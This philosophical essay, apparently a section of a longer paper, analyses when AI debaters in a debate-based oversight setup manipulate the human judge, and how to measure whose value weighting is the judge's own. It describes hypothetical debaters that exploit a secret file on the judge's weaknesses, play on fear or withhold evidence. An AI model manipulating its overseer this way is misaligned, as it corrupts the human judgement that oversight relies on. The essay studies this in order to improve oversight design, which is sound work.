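In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk distinguishes manipulation from persuasion by why the influencer chose a method. He considers manipulation negligent influence, in which the manipulator picks whatever works without caring whether it helps people see the reasons to change their minds. A persuader wants people to change their minds because they see those reasons.

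Klenk tests this with two conditionals. The first is that if the method had not revealed reasons to the person, the influencer would have chosen a different one. The second is that whatever method the influencer chose would have revealed reasons to that person. An influencer who fails either one is manipulating the person. A politician who gives excellent arguments for protecting the environment only because voters care about it fails the first, since he would have used slogans if they had worked better.

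The profiling debater fails for the same reason, even if everything it says about the school is true and relevant. The vivid debater also fails if it repeats the story because it works and would keep repeating it after the judge had understood the danger. Surprisingly, the open debater manipulates too if it argued openly about weights only because judges reward that, and would have described broken arms to a judge who preferred vivid stories. Whether a speech is manipulative therefore depends partly on why the debater gives it, so two debaters could give the same speech and only one of them would be manipulating the judge.

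This is awkward for AI debate as Irving and colleagues proposed it, because their debaters try to win. A debater that learned to reveal reasons only because this wins would be negligent in Klenk's sense, since it would drop the method as soon as something else worked better. Its speeches might still help the judge. Klenk allows for this by separating manipulation from wrongdoing. He thinks lovers and parents of young children often manipulate without doing wrong, because not every relationship requires people to reveal their reasons.

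Klenk's first conditional can be tested experimentally, even though it may be unclear what an AI system cares about. A researcher could run the same debate many times and, in half of the runs, tell the debater that the judge responds to vivid stories and ignores argument. If the debater then switches from arguing about weights to describing broken arms, its concern for reasons was only a means to winning. The models in Carro and colleagues' debates on moral dilemmas were quick to switch sides to suit the judge described to them, which hints at what such a test would find.

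The debate's effect on the judge matters more than the debater's reasons to someone deciding whether to trust a verdict. The debater's reasons still matter to someone deciding whether to use it again, because a debater that argues openly with attentive judges may behave quite differently with a tired one.

### Leaving out what would not help

All four debaters may also omit things. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, imagines Anna trying to persuade Bob of her view on abortion. She knows some true facts about fetal development that Bob would take as evidence against her view. She thinks he would be mistaken, so she keeps them from him. Breakey calls this *rational manipulation*, because Anna uses only sound arguments for a conclusion she believes, but controls what information Bob can reason with.

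Breakey gives several reasons to think Anna wrongs Bob. Bob hasn't agreed to hear a trimmed version of the evidence, and the method would stop working if she told him about it. She also replaces his judgment about what the facts show with her own, though he is entitled to reach his own conclusion. Her belief that he will end up with the right answer doesn't excuse this, partly because people tend to overrate their own rationality.

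Much of what the selective debater does falls outside Breakey's definition. He exempts speakers who put their best points first or frame an argument around them, since nobody has unlimited time. He also thinks it is not plausibly manipulation to leave out something the speaker knows the listener already knows. The judge knows that a rally involves speech, so a debater that never mentions speech hides nothing from her. Leaving out the fact that the group's last ten marches were peaceful is more serious if the debater knows it and the judge does not.

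Limited time also stops being an excuse in a long exchange, because the speaker eventually has room for the inconvenient fact. Breakey doesn't count burying that fact in the fine print as disclosure. A debater that describes the same broken arm in all six of its turns can't plausibly claim that it had no time to mention the ten peaceful marches.

Breakey's definition has two other conditions that matter for debate. First, the speaker must sincerely believe the conclusion. A debater with an assigned side may not, although Breakey adds that an insincere speaker may do wrong in other ways. Second, the listener must have no compelling reason to expect the omission, and a judge who knows she is listening to an advocate has such a reason.

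### Where the accounts disagree

The table applies each account to the four speeches, assuming that the judge knows the debaters are advocates but doesn't know about the file.

| What makes influence manipulative | Open | Selective | Vivid | Profiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It bypasses or subverts reason | No | Probably not | Yes, if fear distorts her thinking | No, if its reasons are good |
| It is hidden from her | No | Probably not | Partly | Yes |
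| It tricks her into misplaced attention | No, if the argument is sound | Only if the dangers deserve less attention | Yes | Only if the school deserves less attention |
| It puts pressure on her | No | No | No | No |
| The debater doesn't care whether it reveals reasons | Depends why it argued openly | Depends why it selected | Probably | Yes |
| It withholds evidence she doesn't expect to lose | No | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not |

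The accounts differ most over the profiling debater. If manipulation depends on what happens in the judge's mind, this debater's speech may be harmless, because the school really is on the route and a good argument about children's safety may deserve her attention. But if manipulation depends on secrecy or on the debater's reasons for choosing the argument, the quality of the speech doesn't excuse it. The vivid debater counts as manipulative on more of the accounts, although it has no file on the judge and may sincerely believe that the city should refuse the permit.

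Part of the disagreement may be about what "manipulation" means. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Shlomo Cohen argues that no single feature makes an influence manipulative. Cases lie on a continuum, depending on factors such as whether someone gets into the target's head, exploits her weaknesses or acts without transparency. The profiling debater gets into the judge's head and acts without transparency, and perhaps also exploits the judge's weaknesses. Anne Barnhill suggests that for many practical purposes, we should identify the feature that prompted the accusation of manipulation and ask whether that feature is a problem.

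This is good advice for anyone designing a debate, because the features call for different remedies. Disclosing the file deals with the secrecy, but the story of the broken arm may keep influencing the judge even after she has been warned about it. Limiting how often a debater may repeat a story helps reduce that influence but leaves the file secret, and a rule against false statements addresses neither problem.

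### Whether a right of reply excuses one-sided emphasis

A lawyer is allowed to dwell on whatever helps her client because another lawyer will dwell on the rest. If the same reasoning applies to AI debate, we should evaluate the whole exchange rather than each debater's argument. A debater that emphasizes one value can then leave the other, such as free speech, to its opponent, and the judge will still hear about both.

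Breakey supports part of this defence. People expect advocates to give only their own side, so a listener can allow for that or look for information elsewhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that misdirection in games and athletic contests may not be wrong at all. A footballer who feints left hasn't wronged the defender who falls for it.

The comparison with games is weaker than it looks because the judge is not competing with the debaters. A defender can feint in return, but the judge can't direct the debaters' attention as they direct hers. The residents who will live with her decision haven't agreed to take part. Her consent to hear two advocates may excuse one-sided speeches, but it doesn't obviously cover the use of a file on her weaknesses.

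The defence works best for the open and selective debaters. An opponent can dispute the claim that a blocked ambulance matters more than a week's delay, and it can mention the value or the peaceful marches that the other side left out. The vivid debater is harder to answer. The opponent can say that one injury in forty marches is a low rate, but a percentage may affect the judge less than a description of someone screaming. The opponent could describe a silenced dissident just as vividly, if it has a true story. That might restore the original balance between the two values, but the judge would then give less weight to whatever neither debater dramatised.

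A reply to the profiling debater can fail even when both debaters have the file on the judge. The debater for the permit would also learn that danger to children moves this judge, and it might answer that a banned march would gather outside the school anyway, without police. The debaters would then have answered each other fully without mentioning free speech, which the judge values and would have considered on her own. Competition would have made the problem worse, because both debaters had the same reason to talk about children.

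Courts don't rely on reply alone either. Breakey mentions the strict rules on telling jurors about a defendant's past misconduct. These rules apply even though such evidence can be true and the defence could answer it. In the United States, Rule 403 of the Federal Rules of Evidence also lets a judge exclude relevant evidence when the risk of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as proof. Both rules guard against true statements that may affect a listener more than a reply can undo. A moderator in an AI debate could also refuse a sixth description of the broken arm, but would have to decide how many descriptions the danger warrants.

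An opponent's reply may also correct the verdict without making the emphasis acceptable. If two equally skilled debaters both play on the judge's fears, their effects may cancel and she may decide as she would have anyway. Many philosophers hold that manipulation can be wrong even when it doesn't harm its target, and on that view both debaters have still wronged her. Someone who cares only about accurate supervision of AI systems could accept this, but a designer who also wants to respect the judge would have a reason to prefer debaters that argue openly about how much weight each value deserves.

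Finally, the courtroom defence depends on everyone knowing who is an advocate. Breakey warns that manipulation becomes possible when roles are unclear, as when someone buys a car from a close friend who sells cars for a living and may expect frank advice while the friend is making a sale. AI systems are especially likely to cause this confusion, because the model arguing against the permit may have helped the same judge with her letters earlier that day. Even if she knows it is now an advocate, she may still listen to it as she would to an adviser.

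## Which weighting counts as the judge's own

Suppose the judge starts the debate about the rally giving free speech and public safety weights of .5 each, and ends it giving free speech .6 and public safety .4. A critic points to the shift and complains that the debater for the permit distorted the judge's weights. The debater's defender replies that the judge had hardly thought about the question before, that .5 was just what came to mind when she was first asked, and that the debate helped her work out what she thinks. To settle this, we need a weighting to compare her final one with. Applying Noggle's account of manipulation requires a similar standard, for how much attention a fact deserves.

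If the debate is meant to find out what this judge would conclude, the weighting used for comparison has to come from her. Moral philosophy might supply one instead if it could show that free speech deserves a weight of .6 here whatever anybody thinks, but the question would then have a known correct answer.

### Preferences made while judging

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic gave a reason to doubt that a judge has her own weights before someone asks for them. In experiments published in 1971, they offered people pairs of bets, one with a good chance of a small prize and one with a small chance of a large prize. Many people chose the first bet but put a higher price on the second. People seem to pay more attention to the size of the prize when they set a price, and to the chance of winning when they choose. Slovic and Lichtenstein came to believe that people often construct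 a preference as they answer, rather than recall one they already have.

*A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992) takes a similar view of political opinions. When interviewers asked the same Americans about relations with Russia and about government services in January and June 1980, only 45 to 55% gave the same answer both times, and about 30% would have done so by chance. Zaller and Feldman explain this instability with three axioms. These are that most people hold opposing considerations on most issues, that they answer by averaging whichever considerations are salient at that moment, and that salience depends partly on chance and partly on what they have thought about recently. The political scientist Philip Converse had instead attributed the instability to people who have no opinion and pick almost at random, while his critics thought that people have stable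 attitudes which vague questions measure badly.

In an invented example, the judge holds ten equally strong considerations about the rally, six for the permit and four against, but only three come to mind each time someone asks her. If chance alone picks the three, she refuses the permit one time in three, and her answers on two occasions match only about 56% of the time. If a debater makes sure that one particular consideration for the permit is among the three, she refuses only one time in six, though she still holds the same ten considerations.

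Zaller and Feldman looked for ambivalence directly in a 1987 survey that interviewed 457 people and reinterviewed 360 of them a month later. Some people described their thoughts right after answering a question, and 36 to 48% of them showed signs of conflict, depending on the issue. Others had to say what each side of the question brought to mind before they answered, and about 75% of them showed signs of conflict. One teacher wanted more government spending in May because of a crisis in education. In June the same teacher wanted cuts because government had grown too big, and did not mention education.

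The teacher seems to have reweighted the values without any debater's help, and neither month's answer is obviously the real one. Chong and Druckman suggest a way to decide by defining a person's "true preferences" as a summary of all the considerations she deems applicable. The teacher's true preference would then be whatever followed from thinking about schools and the size of government together. The judge with ten considerations would permit the rally, so a frame that led her to refuse would distort her verdict.

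That works because the ten considerations were stipulated to be equally strong. Real ones aren't, and thinking of them all may not tell a person how to combine them. Zaller and Feldman describe Vincent Sartori, whom the political scientist Jennifer Hochschild interviewed about whether the government should guarantee incomes. He thought that most rich people didn't deserve their money, but he was also angry at people who refuse to work. He had plenty of considerations, but he couldn't make up his mind because he couldn't decide how much weight to give to productivity. The definition also gives the debater some influence over the result, because which considerations a judge deems applicable can depend on what someone has just told her is at stake.

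### Whether a true point can be too salient

Philosophers who study attention ask how much attention a thing deserves. Watzl, in *The Ethics of Attention*, describes attention as the activity of putting the contents of one's mind in order of priority. Salience is a passive influence on that activity. It is the degree to which something pulls a person to give it priority, and she can go along with the pull or direct her attention elsewhere. He discusses an employer with an unconscious prejudice who dwells on the weak parts of some applicants' CVs and the strong parts of others'. The employer has read the CVs badly, even if every line on them is true.

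Jessie Munton argues in *Prejudice as the misattribution of salience* (2023) that some forms of prejudice consist entirely in how readily different pieces of information come to mind, even if all the information is accurate. In *A Woman First and a Philosopher Second*, Whiteley (2023) describes a related fault, "relative attentional surplus", which means giving one thing too much attention compared with another. Whiteley thinks colleagues who see someone as a woman first and a philosopher second may fail to respect her as a person, even though they believe nothing false about her.

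So a consideration can be more salient than it should be even if everything said about it is true. Whiteley accepts that judging something too salient requires a standard, and uses a moral one, by which attention to something is a surplus if it disrespects, wrongs or harms somebody. This standard fits the case of the philosopher's colleagues well, but it helps the judge less, because attending to danger shows respect for the residents and attending to speech shows respect for the marchers.

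Susanna Siegel, whose work Whiteley cites, argues that a pattern of attention can inherit the irrationality of the attitude that led to it, as the employer's reading inherits the irrationality of the prejudice. A judge who dwells on broken windows because of an irrational fear of crowds would be open to the same criticism. But if she dwells on free speech because a debater mentioned it in every turn, her attention comes from the debater's choice of words, and there may be no irrational attitude for it to inherit.

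Salience can also be a good guide. The University of Oslo's *Two Research Strands and Five Sub-projects*, which describes Watzl's research project, defends the view that salience can play a rational role when it helps a person respond to what her situation demands. If the judge smells smoke, she should stop thinking about the permit. A debater who makes her notice a real danger may likewise bring her attention closer to what the case deserves.

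Applying any of this to weights is also difficult. Watzl thinks that priorities form an ordering but probably not a scale on which one thing could receive exactly twice as much attention as another. The judge might therefore learn from a norm of attention that she has neglected safety, or that the torches have taken over her thinking, but not whether speech should have a weight of .5 or .6. That difference matters because, with the evaluations used so far (+3 for speech, −4 for safety), her verdict changes at about .57. Ordinary decision theory can't settle the question either, since its standard models work with beliefs and desires and have no place for attention, as Watzl (2024) points out in *Attention and Rational Choice*. For cases this close, we have to pick some occasion on which the judge's own weighting deserves to be the standard.

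### The weights she states before the debate

The obvious time to measure the judge's weighting is before either debater has spoken. Of the four measurements discussed here, this is the only one that debaters cannot influence, however skilled they become. If the judge writes her weighting down, she can also hold herself to it later.

Her first answer may still be a poor record of what she thinks. If only about half of people repeat an answer after a few months, a weight of .5 might have been .6 on another day. A questionnaire may also miss some of her views. In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, Zaller came to believe that his 1992 book had understated the force of opinions that elites cannot easily shape and that citizens may be unable to put into words in a survey. A judge could be deeply committed to free speech and discover how deeply only when somebody attacks it.

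An experimenter could reduce the chance variation by asking the judge several times over a month and averaging her answers. Averaging doesn't address the more serious objection that this standard treats every later change in her weights as a distortion, even one she would welcome. People sometimes talk to a friend about a hard decision because they suspect their first thoughts gave something too little weight. If the first thoughts are the standard, the friend can supply facts and correct mistakes of logic but can never improve the weights.

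### The weights she gives after hearing both sides

A judge who has heard both debaters has probably thought of more of the considerations she deems applicable, so her weights should be closer to what Chong and Druckman call her true preferences. Zaller and Feldman's survey gives this some support. People who had to consider both sides of a question before answering made about 3.7 relevant remarks per issue, while those who answered first made 2.9. The two groups also answered different prompts, however. In a debate, each debater has a motive to remind the judge of anything that counts against the other's answer.

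But her weights will then depend on which debater had the stronger frame. Suppose the debater for the permit tells a gripping story about a silenced dissident while the opponent recites injury statistics, and she ends with .6 on speech. If the story had been about a bystander and the statistics about permits, she might have ended with .45. Given the same facts and values, these two weightings can't both be her own. The experiments on competition suggest that even when both frames are strong, a committed judge may end up nearer the middle than she began.

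Running the debate many times with different debaters and averaging the results would remove the chance effect of a single good speech, but not a lasting imbalance in the debaters' material.

People can also hear a point without noticing it. In *Salience and what matters*, Archer imagines a listener at a political rally who is so concerned with the speaker's conclusion that they never notice an obvious fallacy in the argument. A judge who already leans towards the permit could likewise sit through the opponent's whole case and miss its best point.

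### The weights she keeps after an explanation

An experimenter could instead tell the judge that the debater returned to free speech in every turn, and that judges who heard a more even version of the same facts gave speech less weight. If she still says that speech really is what matters here, it seems presumptuous to insist that the weighting isn't hers. If she is annoyed and goes back to .5, she has rejected the influence herself. This standard leaves the decision to her, and it can expose methods that work only while she doesn't know about them, such as the profiling debater's use of her file.

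People can know about an influence and still be affected by it, as those who noticed the slanted model in the city budget experiment seemed to be. A judge who keeps her weight of .6 after the explanation may have endorsed it, or the frame may still be influencing her, and she may not be able to tell which. A judge who dislikes being led might also overcorrect and drop to .4 to show her independence, but that weight would be no more her own than .6.

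The explanation has its own emphasis, too. Whiteley observes in *Order-Based Salience Patterns in Language* that anyone who communicates has to say one thing before another. An explanation that begins "the debater reminded you of a value you hold" will probably leave more judges at .6 than one that begins "the debater kept playing on your love of free speech," even if both go on to report the same facts.

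A control group would show how much of a judge's retreat from speech comes from the explanation itself. These judges would hear an even-handed debate and then be told, falsely but just as sternly, that one-sided emphasis had been used on them. The experimenter would correct the deception afterwards. If they retreated as far as the judges who had heard the one-sided emphasis, the retreat would be weak evidence that emphasis had distorted anyone's weights.

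### The weights she applies to similar cases

The last standard relies on the judge's decisions rather than her stated reasons. After the debate, she decides the hypothetical marches from the three-group experiment, and the experimenter estimates her weights from her answers. If she gives speech a weight of .6 at this rally but about .5 at every march like it, something about this debate has probably changed her weighting, and she should work out why. Most people accept that they should treat like cases alike, so the test holds her to a principle she is likely to share. She also decides the other cases without a debater arguing to her about them.

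However, someone has to choose those cases. The judge will probably appear to give more weight to speech if they are marches by strikers and war veterans, and to safety if they are gatherings of football supporters. The judge might also have a good reason to treat this rally differently, in which case the difference reflects good judgment.

A parallel case can act as a frame, as the question about American reporters did in the old survey about Communist ones. A researcher who asked about American reporters to check what people really thought about Communist ones would have changed their answer. Presenting many cases in a random order, with some that favour each side, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because a long series of cases about permits may lead the judge to think that consistency matters more than anything peculiar to the rally.

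### One judge measured four ways

The figures here are invented. The judge rates speech at +3 and safety at −4, as before, and she hears one of two debates about the rally. In the *repetition* debate, the debater for the permit stresses free speech in every turn, and the opponent's reply is weaker. In the *delay* debate, the debater for the permit argues that she has been treating a refusal as a mere postponement, and describes a speaker who waited years for a permit and what it was like for him to watch his cause lose its urgency. She already knew that officials can postpone a march, and her estimate of what this city will do doesn't change, but she had never thought about what such a wait involves.

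| When the experimenter measures her weights | Weight on speech, repetition debate | Verdict | Weight on speech, delay debate | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the debate | .50 | Refuse (−0.5) | .50 | Refuse (−0.5) |
| After both sides | .60 | Permit (+0.2) | .60 | Permit (+0.2) |
| After an explanation | .58 | Permit (+0.06) | .60 | Permit (+0.2) |
| In similar cases, after the debate | .54 | Refuse (−0.22) | .60 | Permit (+0.2) |

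After the repetition debate, the standards split evenly. The judge mostly stands by her new weighting when she hears how it came about, but she doesn't apply it to other marches. After the delay debate, only the weights she stated beforehand count against the permit. She keeps the new weighting after hearing how it came about, applies it elsewhere, and can say what changed her mind. She seems to have learned something about what free speech is worth to her, and it would be odd to call this a distortion just because she hadn't learned it a week earlier. An experimenter who measured her weights only before and after each debate could not tell the two debates apart, because both would show a rise from .50 to .60.

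Learning a fact can change the judge's verdict without changing her weights. Suppose the police show her a plan that would keep the marchers well away from everyone else, and her evaluation of safety improves from −4 to −2. With equal weights her score is now (.5 × 3) + (.5 × −2) = +0.5, and she permits the rally. Because only her evaluation has changed, none of the four standards gives grounds for objecting. The experimenter still has to ask what she believes, because otherwise the new verdict could be mistaken for a change in her weights.

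The choice between standards doesn't always matter. It matters after the repetition debate, where the four weights on speech run from .50 to .60 and the verdict changes at .57. But if the judge had rated safety at −2 from the start, the verdict would change at .40, and she would permit the rally on all four weights. We could then call the verdict her own, even though her exact weights would still be uncertain.

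When the verdict depends on the standard, it makes sense to show the judge the disagreement. After the repetition debate, she could look at her answers on the other marches and say whether this one differs. She might reply that this march is the group's only chance to be heard before an election, which would justify giving speech more weight here than elsewhere. If she can find no difference, the repetition is the most likely reason for the gap, and there is a better case for treating .54 as her own weighting. Or, like Sartori, she may go back and forth, aware of every consideration but with no idea how to combine them. In that case "undecided" describes her values better than either verdict, and a debate that forces her to choose will record a preference she doesn't have.
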